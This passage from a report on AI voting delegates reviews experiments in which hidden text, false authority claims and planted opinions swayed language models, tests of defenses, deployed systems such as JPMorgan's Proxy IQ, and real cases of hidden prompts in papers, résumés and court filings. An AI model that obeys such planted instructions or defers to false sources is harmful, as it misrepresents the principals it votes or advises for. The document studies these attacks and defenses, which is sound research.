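Running the same delegate on each ballot with and without the attack requires far fewer votes, because the delegate's usual mistakes appear in both runs. Language models can answer the same question differently on different days, so the researcher should also repeat the clean run to see how often the vote changes without an attack. Most of the experiments below use some form of this paired comparison, but not all of them repeat the clean run.

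### Two delegates and two successful attacks

The experiment in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* compared advice before and after an attack. As described in the first section, hidden text reversed the advice of Andrew Hall's personal delegate, and claims of investor support reversed his ISS imitation's advice on a Disney proposal. The personal delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and the imitation on the older Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic has since replaced both models.

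Hall measured the faithfulness of the ISS imitation before attacking it. He gave it principles like those of ISS and tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals, where it agreed with ISS more than 90 percent of the time. That is well above the 75 percent that Lee and Souther's model reached on thousands of proposals, but the small sample makes the estimate imprecise. If the imitation matched ISS on 32 of the 35, its true rate could be anywhere from about 78 to 97 percent. Hall also says he got this result "with the right prompt". If he adjusted the instructions while checking them against the same 35 proposals, agreement would probably be lower on new ones.

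The number of attacks is even smaller. Hall reports one successful attack on each delegate and doesn't say how many attempts failed. He also doubts that either attack is realistic. The proponent of an important proposal would take a serious risk by hiding text in it, and the section Hall added to the Disney proposal, which told the AI how to evaluate it, would look out of place in a document with a standard format.

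Hall noticed that the ISS imitation was much harder to sway than a model without the ISS principles, which he could move with a variety of rewordings. A detailed voting policy may therefore offer some protection, since it gives the model grounds for its vote that don't depend on the proposal's rhetoric. He gives no figures for this difference, but it would take little effort to test properly.

### Claims of authority

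Both of Hall's attacks included false claims about who supported a proposal. Other researchers have run larger tests of whether language models defer to such claims, though mostly on factual questions.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then asked again with a short note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the note. Grok-4.20 switched to the wrong answer 87.5 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 44.7 percent, and Gemini-3.1-Pro only 0.6 percent. Five models with publicly available weights switched between 45 and 83 percent of the time. Kumar and Chopra tried several wordings of the note on these five models and found that a claim of verification worked best and a tentative suggestion worked least well.

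The same false answer had much less effect on some models when it came from a user claiming to be an expert. For GPT-5.4, the verified source raised the share of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the supposed expert lowered it by 3.1. This suggests that training models not to agree with whatever users assert, as developers have tried to do, doesn't necessarily protect them against false sources. That matters for a voting delegate because it gets most of its information from sources.

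Kumar and Chopra also looked for the cause inside the models. They recorded a model's internal activity with and without the false source, calculated the average difference, and subtracted it while the model was answering. In three model families, this lowered agreement with the false source by 64 to 78 points. Subtracting the equivalent difference for a user's claim lowered it by 11 points at most. The models seem to process claims from sources and claims from users partly separately, so a developer would have to test and correct a model's response to each.

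A related correction cut Qwen3.5's agreement with false sources on trivia from 43 to 5 percent, but GPT-OSS's only from 60 to 44 percent. It also requires access to a model's inner workings, which most firms that rent a model don't have. Kumar and Chopra didn't check whether the corrected models still learned from accurate sources, and a delegate that resisted deception by ignoring every source would be useless to its principal.

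Other experiments support the general finding. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that wrong endorsements sway models more as the endorser's stated expertise rises, and that models that reason at length before answering are about as susceptible as others. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found a limit to the effect. Attributing evidence to prestigious bodies such as the World Health Organization moved four models toward clearly false claims, but away from claims worded in absolute terms.

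A delegate could be easier to sway on a shareholder proposal than on trivia, because it may have no firm view of the proposal, whereas the model already knew the right trivia answer that it gave up. It could also be harder to sway, because its principal's policy may settle the vote regardless of who supports the proposal. Support from other investors can be a legitimate reason to vote for something, so a delegate should check whether claims of such support are true rather than ignore them all.

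One experiment did involve policy questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had language models try to change other models' votes on social and legal issues, and nearly all the persuaders succeeded more than half the time. But they could respond to the voter's doubts in conversation, whereas a ballot text has to be written in advance.

### One planted opinion among five

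The third chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, written with three co-authors, contains the most systematic study of attacks in a political setting. It uses opinions that participants in a 2023 British experiment wrote on questions such as the minimum wage and universal basic income. The participants worked in groups of about five, and a language model summarized each group's views in a consensus statement. The model serves a whole group rather than one principal, but like a voting delegate, it has to weigh text from several people, one of whom may be trying to control it.

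Gudiño-Rosero tested seven fairly small models on 62 yes-or-no questions. In each attack, a planted text replaced one participant's opinion. Each text argued for or against the policy using one of five approaches: direct orders to the model, assertions that the group could never agree, emotional appeals, invented expert endorsements or invented statistics. A classifier labeled every consensus statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The misalignment rate is the share of cases where the label changed after the attack. The analysis covers 35,521 pairs of statements, all from cases where the model had correctly reported the group's majority before the attack.

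Groups without a clear majority were the most vulnerable. Attacks in favor of a policy turned 79 percent of ambiguous statements and 58 percent of opposing ones into agreement. Attacks against a policy were less effective, turning 49 percent of ambiguous statements and 35 percent of supportive ones into disagreement. Ambiguous statements were easier to change in all seven models.

Some of this effect occurs even when the model isn't fooled. Suppose three people in a group oppose a policy and two support it, and the planted text replaces one of the opponents, leaving the real opinions tied at two each. If the model counts the planted text as a sincere fifth opinion, supporters win by three to two. If it detects the attack and excludes the text, the group has no majority. The label changes in both cases, even though the model made no mistake in the second. Replacing a single opinion matters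 most in closely divided groups.

Direct orders and assertions that no agreement was possible worked best. Emotional appeals, invented endorsements and invented statistics worked less well. This seems to conflict with Kumar and Chopra's results, but the tasks were different. A model answering a trivia question needs evidence, and a verified source looks like good evidence. A model summarizing a group is supposed to report what people think, so an opinion that cites an expert is still only one opinion. A voting delegate does some of both tasks, so both kinds of attack could work on it.

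In nearly all the models, attacks also succeeded more often when they favored positions in the manifestos of right-wing unionist parties than when they favored those of left-wing parties that want independence for parts of the United Kingdom. This may partly reflect the participants' own views rather than a political preference in the models, because an attack can't win over a group that already agrees with it.

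### What the defenses changed

Gudiño-Rosero then tried to protect one of the models, LLaMA 3.1 8B, by adding three defenses one after another. First, a detector, a language model that reasons about each text, deleted opinions that looked like attacks. Next, software replaced each remaining opinion with a label for its stance and a short list of reasons, so LLaMA never saw the original wording. Finally, the researchers trained LLaMA with rewards for listing every participant's stance and working out the majority before it wrote the statement.

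| Defense | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to count stances | 20.2% |
| Detector and structured opinions, with a calculator tool instead of the training | 29.6% |
| Two existing methods of making a model resist injected text | 46–47% |

The detector caught 99.3 percent of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, yet the misalignment rate fell by only 10 points, to 47.7 percent. Missed attacks can account for less than one point of that, so almost all of it must come from how the model handled the remaining opinions. According to the thesis, models without special training are bad at working out a majority, which fits the large improvement from training and the smaller one from a calculator.

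Much of the apparent weakness against manipulation was therefore ordinary unfaithfulness. Under attacks that argued against a policy, 21 percent of the fully defended model's ambiguous statements also changed to agreement, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Counting such cases as successful attacks overstates what an interested party could achieve, but they should stay in the score because the principals still get a statement that misrepresents them.

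The defenses also changed the model's stance in about 15 percent of cases where there was no attack. Reducing an opinion to a label and a few reasons loses nuance, and the model that writes the reasons can get them wrong. If a shareholder supports a proposal only under certain conditions, the label and reasons might leave those conditions out.

The 99.3 percent detection rate applies to texts that the researchers wrote without trying to fool that detector. Gudiño-Rosero expects real attackers to study any published detector and write texts that evade it. The tests also left out attacks that look like computer code or gibberish to people, and they covered only one small model. The ranking of the defenses is probably more informative than the exact percentages, since a stronger model might count correctly without special training.

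### Gaining influence over other people's delegates

When delegates negotiate with one another, an interested party can gain influence through its own delegate, without planting anything. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 5,947 simulated discussions. In each, five agents, each representing an imaginary person, discussed how to divide a budget among four AI policy priorities, and another model wrote the group's decision.

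The study measures a person's influence by how much of the final budget matches the budget that person wanted. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group settles on 25 percent each, 20 percent of the money goes somewhere other than where that person wanted it, so the match is 80 percent.

People did better when they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferred numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and those running on Mistral Large had less influence than those on the other four models. Whether an agent argued with logic or with personal stories made no clear difference. With this many discussions, even a small effect can be statistically significant, so these results are stronger evidence of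 which tactics help than of any tactic having a large effect.

Anthis and colleagues also had 746 Americans take part, each alongside four AI agents with invented backgrounds. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one complained that theirs had been "steamrolled". When asked about possible risks, 80 percent of participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating the system.

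None of the winning tactics would count as an attack, and none involves planted instructions that a detector could flag. If every principal used them, much of the advantage would cancel out. But a company or campaign with many votes at stake can afford to run a few hundred trial discussions to find the best settings, while most individuals would leave their delegate on its defaults.

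## AI voting delegates in use and who controls them

Unlike experimenters, people outside the company that operates a delegate can rarely read its instructions or run the same ballot twice, with and without an attack. They have to rely on what the company discloses about who writes the instructions, what the system reads, whether it advises or votes, and who can inspect its record. They also need to know who has a commercial stake in the result.

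### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

In early January 2026, news organizations obtained a memo announcing that JPMorgan's asset management business would replace proxy advisors with a system called Proxy IQ for votes at American companies. According to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, Proxy IQ runs on the firm's own investment data platform and analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual meetings.

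Press accounts differ on how much JPMorgan would rely on the AI platform. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, writes that the bank would rely "solely" on it. Romanek, in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the platform would make recommendations to portfolio managers.

JPMorgan's rules fit the Journal's account better. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) fix some votes in advance, unless staff follow a procedure to override them. Votes on executive pay, mergers, contested elections and environmental and social proposals are decided case by case. An administrator can send these to the portfolio managers, or settle them without the managers if JPMorgan has enough experience with similar votes. Two teams of managers can vote their clients'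 shares in opposite directions. Proxy IQ therefore seems to recommend votes rather than cast them, but this is an inference, because the guidelines' account of the voting process doesn't mention Proxy IQ or AI.

Under the guidelines, the people who decide JPMorgan's votes review only in-house research for American companies, but may also use outside research for companies elsewhere. This makes lobbying ISS a much less useful way to influence JPMorgan's votes, but it also removes a check on errors. ISS and Glass Lewis disagreed on Microsoft's Proposal 9, for example, and an investor who subscribed to both could see that and look into why. If a misleading passage in an American company's proxy statement causes an error in Proxy IQ's analysis, JPMorgan's managers will have no outside report that might contradict the analysis.

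Outside voting firms still administer JPMorgan's voting instructions at every company, and they decide some votes themselves, including all votes for the bank's "Tax-Smart Index" strategies.

Reports of the assets involved differ because they measure different things. ESG Today gives over $4.5 trillion, the amount that JPMorgan's asset and wealth management division manages. Torrenzano gives more than $7 trillion in "client assets", which in JPMorgan's accounts also include custody, brokerage and deposit accounts. Both figures include bonds, cash and foreign stocks, so neither is the value of the shares that Proxy IQ advises on. Neither shows the percentage of votes JPMorgan controls at a particular company, which would matter most to an interested party.

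JPMorgan publishes its votes, and its American mutual funds must file theirs with the SEC. Those records show how JPMorgan voted in 2026, but not what Proxy IQ recommended or how often the managers disagreed with it. Nobody appears to have published an analysis that isolates Proxy IQ's effect on those votes.

Comparing JPMorgan's votes with those from earlier years would help only a little in showing the effect of AI. The company had already said that it would stop taking proxy advisors' recommendations and rely on its in-house team, so a change in its votes could have come from that decision or from its use of AI. Its votes at foreign companies, where its managers can still read outside research, could be a rough comparison group.

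### The bank's business with issuers

JPMorgan also sells banking services to many of the companies whose shares it votes. For example, its bankers might advise a company on a merger while its funds own shares in that company. The bank may earn a larger fee if shareholders approve the deal. Proxy IQ would then be advising on a vote in which its operator has a financial interest.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management acknowledges this kind of conflict. Its examples include votes where opposing management could damage its relationship with a client, and votes where another part of JPMorgan is acting as investment banker or helping a company fend off activists. In these cases, it may remove or wall off staff who know about the conflict, follow a guideline that determines the vote, or hand the decision to an independent outside firm. It also keeps sales and marketing staff out of voting decisions and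 writes down how it resolves each conflict.

Handing over the vote is the strongest of these measures, and it involves the kind of firm that Proxy IQ was supposed to make unnecessary. As an exception, when another part of JPMorgan is working on the matter, the asset managers can ask an internal committee to let them vote against the proposal themselves. This makes sense for a merger, because a vote against the deal goes against the bank's interest. But if the bank is helping a company resist an activist's proposal, a vote against that proposal is what the bank's client wants. The committee can refuse the request, so the safeguard depends on its judgment.

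Following a guideline protects clients only where the guideline gives a definite answer. It offers little protection on subjects decided case by case, such as executive pay, where a company's management has the most personal interest in the result.

Walls between staff also need some adaptation for software. The business news a model reads can reveal that JPMorgan is advising on a merger, even if no banker speaks to the voting team. But an engineer can control and log what a model reads far more completely than a compliance officer can control office conversation. The guidelines describe walls between people and do not explain what Proxy IQ may read about the bank's clients.

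Outsiders could test for favoritism more directly at JPMorgan than at ISS, which keeps its consulting clients' names confidential. JPMorgan's role in large mergers and share offerings is usually public, and so are its votes. A researcher could compare its support for management at companies that had recently hired the bank with its support at similar companies that had not. The comparison would miss clients whose business with the bank is private, and it would not show whether the software or the managers caused any difference.

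### Other investors and proxy advisors

JPMorgan and Wells Fargo are replacing outside advice, but other managers can use AI more narrowly, to prepare research for the people who vote. *AI and the Future of Proxy Research* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes the problem this is meant to solve. Contentious votes need the most analysis, but information about them tends to arrive last, and staff never look at some of the late research. An AI tool can read and summarize late documents within minutes, but staff who had no time to read them will probably not have time to check the summary against them. The tool could therefore have the most influence on contentious votes, which matter most.

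Lindsey Stewart of the research firm Morningstar Sustainalytics told IPE, a pensions magazine, that managers using AI must show that they can defend their decisions with evidence. This is reasonable, but a written explanation of each vote would not be enough, because a language model can write a plausible one for either side. A critic in Net Zero Investor worries more about accountability when AI makes subjective decisions on contested issues such as climate strategy.

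Proxy advisors are adopting AI too. Glass Lewis is moving to customized advice, which will give its clients more control over the values behind a recommendation, but Glass Lewis will still run the system that applies those values.

The public website ProxyAnalyst is more open than any of these. It applies a published voting policy to company filings and posts the results. For Goldman Sachs's April 2026 meeting, ProxyAnalyst's *2026 Annual Meeting Analysis* (2026) marked all 13 directors, the executive pay plan and the auditor "FOR". It listed the policy's version number and a confidence rating of medium, and linked to the filing. The site states that its analysis is not proxy voting advice, but marking an item "FOR" amounts to a recommendation.

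Readers can check the site's reasons. Its case for re-electing Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, opens with the company's three-year return of 189.8 percent, which anyone can look up. Companies can also study the policy and the results, and write their next filing to fit the policy. This helps them more if the policy considers their own account of how carefully the board set executive pay than if it considers only past returns, which rewording can't change.

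### AI delegates in DAOs

In many DAOs, token holders can assign their voting power to a delegate's account. If the DAO votes on-chain (on a public blockchain), anyone can see how the account voted and with how much voting power, without waiting for an annual filing or asking the operator for a record. Blockful, a company that works on DAO governance, has an AI delegate that votes on-chain.

The blockchain doesn't show why a delegate voted as it did. If a delegate supports a grant to a software company, it may have judged the grant worthwhile, it may have obeyed an instruction hidden in the proposal, or its developer may own part of the company. The record would be the same in all three cases. A long series of votes for the same company's grants would look suspicious, but a single improperly influenced vote would not.

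The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, has described plans for "digital twins", AI delegates that would learn each member's preferences and vote on the member's behalf. A Blockful delegate applies one set of instructions to all the voting power it holds, while digital twins would in principle have a separate set for each member. The developer would still choose how the twins learn preferences and what they do when a member's preference is unclear. Those choices could affect many votes, since the experiments on simulated voters and on Habermolt suggest that models fall back on their own defaults when they have little information about a person.

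### Chatbots that advise voters

A general-purpose chatbot becomes a voting delegate when a voter asks it which candidate or ballot measure to support. It can give bad answers even when no interested party has influenced it. A wrong registration deadline, for example, can keep someone from voting, but it helps an interested party only if such mistakes affect one side's supporters more than the other's. These mistakes are easier to find than bad political advice because election offices publish the right answers. No such answer exists for which candidate suits a particular voter, so the German study could only compare Gemini's advice with a formula's.

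The AI company writes a chatbot's standing instructions, and the voter adds a question and perhaps some personal details. The company may have its own interest in the result, such as when a voter asks about a local measure to restrict data centers that the company needs. Conversations are private, so outsiders can only test the chatbot by posing as voters. These tests can miss problems that depend on a voter's personal details or choice of words.

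### Standing instructions to vote with the board

Automatic voting can help an interested party even without AI. In September 2025, SEC staff told ExxonMobil that they would not recommend enforcement action against a program in which individual shareholders instruct the company to vote their shares as its board recommends at every future meeting. Goldman Sachs and Tesla got similar letters a year later (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). Companies favor these programs because individuals tend to support management when they vote, but only about 30 percent of them vote, compared with roughly 77 percent of institutions.

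Goldman's 2025 meeting shows how much a program could matter. Shareholders cast roughly a third of their votes against $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives, and about a quarter of the shares did not vote. For every 100 shares, then, about 50 were for, 25 were against and 25 were missing, which gives 67 percent support. If a third of the missing shares had voted with the board, support would have been

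(50 + 8.3) / (75 + 8.3) = 70 percent.

ISS reviews how a board responds to a vote on executive pay when support falls below 70 percent. If all the unvoted shares had counted as support, Goldman's result would have reached 75 percent. The program could therefore have spared the board some scrutiny without changing any shareholder's mind. Individuals own about 30 percent of Goldman, so there are probably enough unvoted shares to reach the ISS threshold, but nobody knows how many of their owners would enroll. Companies made little use of these programs in the 2026 proxy season, so there are no results to examine yet.

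Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* that the only instruction shareholders can give Tesla's program is to follow the board. They can apply it to every vote or exclude contested director elections and major deals such as mergers. The program submits their votes as soon as Tesla files its final proxy statement, before shareholders have received it. They can change any vote or leave the program for free, and they get a reminder at least once a year.

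Goldman also plans to promote its program to current employees and former partners, who together own more than 7.6 percent of its stock. Employees might worry about refusing to enroll. In *The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2026), SEC staff relied on Goldman's assurances that enrollment would not affect anyone's pay or promotion and that the company would take steps to prevent misuse of the enrollment list.

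The shareholder activist James McRitchie called the approved design "blatantly one-sided" and argued that shareholders should be able to set standing instructions based on their own priorities. SEC staff have since said that companies don't have to offer this, but that a program could let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations. That third party might one day be an AI delegate.

A one-sided program is not necessarily captured, since someone who trusts Tesla's board and knowingly signs up gets what they asked for. The problem arises when their instruction applies to a vote they did not foresee. For example, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has hinted at a merger with SpaceX, his rocket company, and a shareholder who chose the broader option would automatically vote for it if the board supported it. Some shareholders would be happy with that, but others would have objected if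 they had read the proposal, which the program gives them less reason to do.

### Vanguard's policy menu

Vanguard, one of the largest managers of index funds, offers pass-through voting through its Investor Choice program, which lets investors choose from a menu of voting policies. Vanguard (2026) reported 507,000 participants, up from 82,000 a year earlier, and said participating assets had grown from $9 billion to $151 billion.

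Participants chose as follows, measured by assets.

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote with the company's board | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
| The fund's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones "Wealth-Focused" policy | Not offered | Not offered | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis environmental, social and governance (ESG) policy | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| No vote (2023–2024) or votes that mirror other shareholders' (2025–2026) | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

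The 38 percent for the board-aligned policy is a share of the money invested, not of participants, so an investor with $1 million counts as much as 100 investors with $10,000 each. Among investors with Vanguard accounts, 38 percent of those under 30 chose the ESG policy, compared with 16 percent of those aged 62 to 80.

Participating assets grew mainly because more assets became eligible. In 2025, $9 billion of the $264 billion in eligible assets participated, or 3.4 percent (Vanguard, 2025). Vanguard then opened the program to many more funds, including its S&P 500 index fund, whose two share classes ThinkAdvisor (2025) valued at about $1.4 trillion together. By July 2026, about $4 trillion was eligible and $151 billion participated, or 3.8 percent. Enrollment became simpler in March 2026, when the voting website that many shareholders already used began to support the program, but the participating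 share of assets hardly changed.

For the other 96 percent, the fund's manager decides the vote by default, and some of these investors may be content with that. Among those who actively chose a policy, only 28 percent of assets went to the fund's own. This figure probably understates support for the fund's policy among the rest, since people who dislike the default have more reason to enroll. Whoever sets the default still decides far more votes than are cast under any policy that investors actively chose.

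The evidence that the menu influences votes is weaker. The Egan-Jones policy immediately drew 23 percent of participating assets when Vanguard added it in 2025. The three other main policies lost between 6 and 8 percentage points each, which suggests that some investors had been choosing the option that seemed closest to their views. But the ESG policy's share had fallen from 45 to 24 percent the year before, when the menu did not change. New investors joined each year, and they may have had different preferences. Vanguard would have to show different menus to randomly chosen groups to separate the two explanations.

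AI delegates will also need default policies for users who skip the questionnaire. A company that wanted to influence a popular voting app would gain more from a small change to those defaults than from adding an option in its favor.

### What outsiders can check

| System | Who writes the instructions | What it reads | Advises or votes | What outsiders can inspect | Who has a commercial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
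| Proxy IQ | JPMorgan | Data from over 3,000 annual meetings | Advises portfolio managers | Voting guidelines and final votes | JPMorgan, which does business with issuers |
| AI delegates in DAOs | The developer, partly the member in NEAR's plans | Proposals, and possibly forum posts | Can vote | Every on-chain vote | The developer and large token holders |
| Chatbots asked about elections | The AI company, then the user | Training data and often web pages | Advises | Answers to test questions | The AI company, on measures that affect it |
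| Company-run voting programs | The issuer | Only the board's recommendation | Votes | The terms of the program | The issuer's management |
| Vanguard's Investor Choice | Vanguard and the firms on its menu | Depends on the policy | Votes | Policies and total take-up | Vanguard and the firms whose policies it offers |

The company-run programs are the most one-sided systems in the table, but also the easiest to understand, because a shareholder needs to know only one rule and can easily see who benefits from it. The AI systems may serve their principals much better, but outsiders are less likely to notice when they don't.

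Capture is hard to detect from published votes because an interested party needs to win only a few of them. Suppose an asset manager votes on 30,000 items a year and companies capture its delegate on 30. Its overall support for management would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation. Nobody appears to have documented the capture of any of the AI systems in the table, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

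To investigate a suspicious vote, an outsider would need the delegate's instructions at the time, the documents it read and its original recommendation. Even the operator may not have kept all of these. J.P. Morgan Asset Management keeps copies of documents "created by JPMAM personnel" that were material to a voting decision. That wording covers research written by analysts, but it is unclear whether it also covers recommendations generated by Proxy IQ.

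## Documents and web content written to sway AI readers

Published votes rarely reveal capture, but interested parties also leave evidence of their efforts in what they write, and many now write partly for AI readers. These efforts matter to a principal only if they change the AI's output and, through it, a decision. There is plenty of evidence that interested parties try to sway AI readers and some that they change AI output, but hardly any that they change decisions.

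### Company filings

Companies were adjusting their filings for software long before chatbots existed. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues measured a company's machine readership by how often programs downloaded its filings and how much of its stock belonged to investors equipped with AI. Companies with higher machine readership made their filings easier for software to process and used fewer words that algorithms score as negative.

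Companies with more machine readers might have had less bad news, so the study relies on timing. In 2011, the finance professors Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, which gave investors' software a standard way to score tone. In 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that can classify tone from context. Cao and colleagues used both events to link the fall in negative tone to machine readers. A company whose business had merely improved would have no particular reason to change its wording when a new scoring tool came out. The link was also stronger at companies that needed outside financing or faced less litigation risk, which had more to gain or less to lose from sounding cheerful.

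This is good evidence that companies tried to influence their scores and that the scores changed. A program that counts negative words will give a better score to a filing with fewer of them, regardless of the news it reports. But a better score does not necessarily change an investor's decision, and a 2026 language model can recognize bad news in mild words far better than a word counter.

Companies can also respond to AI readers by telling them less, and a voting delegate can't weigh facts that a company never published. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* found that companies whose disclosures were processed more by AI cut back on voluntary ones after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. One explanation it proposes is that AI systems sometimes invent facts, which helps to hide deliberate omissions.

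By 2026, firms that help companies produce proxy statements were advertising that they could write for AI. DFIN's *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026) recommends clear headings, consistent terms and exact figures in place of phrases like "significantly more than". Labrador's *Making Board Disclosures AI Legible* (2026) shows how to replace a chart of directors' skills with a text table, because the chart uses icons that people grasp at a glance but software can't read. Most of these changes would help any reader, and a delegate that reads the table correctly serves its principal better. Neither firm offers evidence that a redesigned proxy statement has changed a vote.

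In its sales pitch, Labrador cites a survey in which only 2 percent of institutional investors said they did not use AI when reviewing company filings. Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions* points out that the survey covered investment decisions, not voting. Morrison (2026), in *Institutional Investors’ Use of AI Is Accelerating*, reports that only 41 percent of investors in the survey regularly used AI to analyze filings.

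More worryingly, Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models are likely to miss or play down bad news, though it names none. Its evidence is a class taught by Bradford Levy at the University of Chicago, in which students try to get a more favorable AI reading of a filing just by reordering its sections. This works because some models give less weight to the middle of a document. Other students then try to undo the bias. The class shows that reordering a filing can change an AI's output, but it doesn't show that companies do this.

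*Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, predicts that companies and activists will move beyond wording and try to influence which data sources investors' AI tools use and how much weight the tools give each one. This would closely resemble the old practice of lobbying proxy advisors over their policies.

### Hidden text in papers, résumés and court filings

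Some academics have hidden instructions for AI reviewers in their papers. In mid-2025, journalists found such prompts in 17 papers whose lead authors worked at 14 institutions (Schneier, *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*). The prompts, often in white or microscopic type, included "give a positive review only". Lin counted 18 such manuscripts (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). The most elaborate prompts gave the reviewer a framework for evaluating the paper, much like the section that Andrew Hall added to the Disney proposal in his trial.

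It is less clear that these prompts worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a simple test in which a language model reviewed one of the real papers with and without its hidden prompt. The model ignored the order not to mention any negatives, and it gave the paper a very high rating both times. A test on a mediocre paper would have been more informative, since its rating would have had room to rise.

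*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes controlled studies in which the text of papers swayed AI reviewers. Hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses reported by several AI reviewing systems. In another study, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. The rewriting result may matter more for voting, because a proposal's sponsor can test honest drafts on an AI model without having to conceal anything.

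None of this shows that a hidden prompt got a paper accepted. Lin searched Google Scholar in July 2025 and found no such prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers. This is weak reassurance, because authors could have removed the prompts after review.

Job applications give a better idea of how common hidden text is. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ. One of its detectors compares the text that software extracts from each page with an image of the page, to find words a person would not see. About 1 percent of the résumés contained deliberately hidden text. The share jumped in 2024 and has since dipped slightly.

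More than 90 percent of this hidden text listed extra skills or invented experience to match what the employer was searching for, and contained no instructions. Zhang and colleagues call this prompt injection too, although an AI system that falls for it is misled by a false claim rather than following an instruction. Fewer than one résumé in 1,000 contained a hidden instruction. The figures measure attempts, so they don't show how many of these applicants got an interview they would otherwise have missed. Some applicants may also have been targeting older keyword-matching software.

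Better defenses against hidden commands would not fully protect delegates, because ordinary words can also mislead them, as the false claim of investor support did in Hall's Disney trial. Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* overstates these defenses when it tells marketers that language models now ignore hidden commands and treat them as ordinary words.

Litigants have also tried hidden instructions. In May 2026, a Brazilian labor court sanctioned two lawyers whose petition contained white-on-white text aimed at the court's AI tool, according to Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking*. In August, a Connecticut judge sanctioned a self-represented man who hid text telling any AI system to agree with his motions. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that the judge noticed odd white space while reading the file on paper. These attempts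 failed, but successful ones are less likely to be discovered.

### Candidates in chatbot answers

Political campaigns want chatbots to find and repeat their material, so they seldom need to hide anything from them. Consultants call the work of getting material into chatbots' answers "answer engine optimization," after the search engine optimization that businesses use to climb Google's rankings.

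The clearest example comes from the campaign of Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, reported in the New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). When asked whom to support in the primary, a chatbot recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, for her focus on small businesses. A tool called CampSight advised Lloyd to improve his online presence. He then published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbot recommended him instead.

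This was only one comparison, but the page plausibly made the difference, since the chatbots previously had little information about Lloyd. It is harder to decide whether the chatbot was captured, because Lloyd published facts about himself under his own name, which is ordinary campaigning. Still, a voter might reasonably ignore the recommendation after learning that it changed because one candidate improved his website.

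Obscure contests seem the easiest to influence. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a Denver-area transit board who found that chatbots didn't recognize the office as real. He got himself and his opponents listed on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that chatbots would find the race. His effort probably left voters better informed. Additions to public pages can also spread quickly. Caucus AI, which tracks chatbot answers about candidates, found that new Wikipedia content reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes.

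In prominent races, a campaign's own pages compete with a lot of news coverage. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, which found that chatbots often cited Senator Jon Ossoff's detailed, clearly labeled campaign pages. But chatbots cited news coverage most, and the study didn't test what would have happened with worse pages. Few independent sources write about a typical shareholder proposal, so it is more like the transit board race.

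The people who build these tools tend to make the strongest claims for them. Jordan Haines, whose team at the progressive group Run for Something built CampSight, told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots tell voters. Beth Simone Noveck, a Northeastern University professor who studies AI and democracy, told the Times that the process is very hard to control. Six months before the midterms, most strategists NOTUS interviewed had barely started trying to influence chatbots. One exception was the liberal group American Bridge, which publishes its research against Republican candidates in a form chatbots can easily find.

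Lloyd lost the primary. Clay County's *2026 Primary Election Summary* (2026) gives him 782 votes to Lakins's 2,380 in unofficial results, so about 800 of her voters would have had to switch for him to win. Caucus AI estimates that at least 16 million Americans, roughly one registered voter in ten, were getting election information from AI. At that rate, only about 300 people in Lloyd's primary would have consulted AI. The new recommendation may have swayed some of them, but not enough to change the result.

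Run for Something partly blames chatbots for Tom Steyer's defeat in California's primary for governor. Its case study, quoted in beSpacific's *A New AI Tool Lets Candidates See What Chatbots Are Telling Voters*, found that AI ranked Steyer sixth among candidates on issues such as the cost of living, but voters placed him third. The case study doesn't compare voters who used chatbots with voters who didn't, so it doesn't show whether more favorable answers would have helped him.

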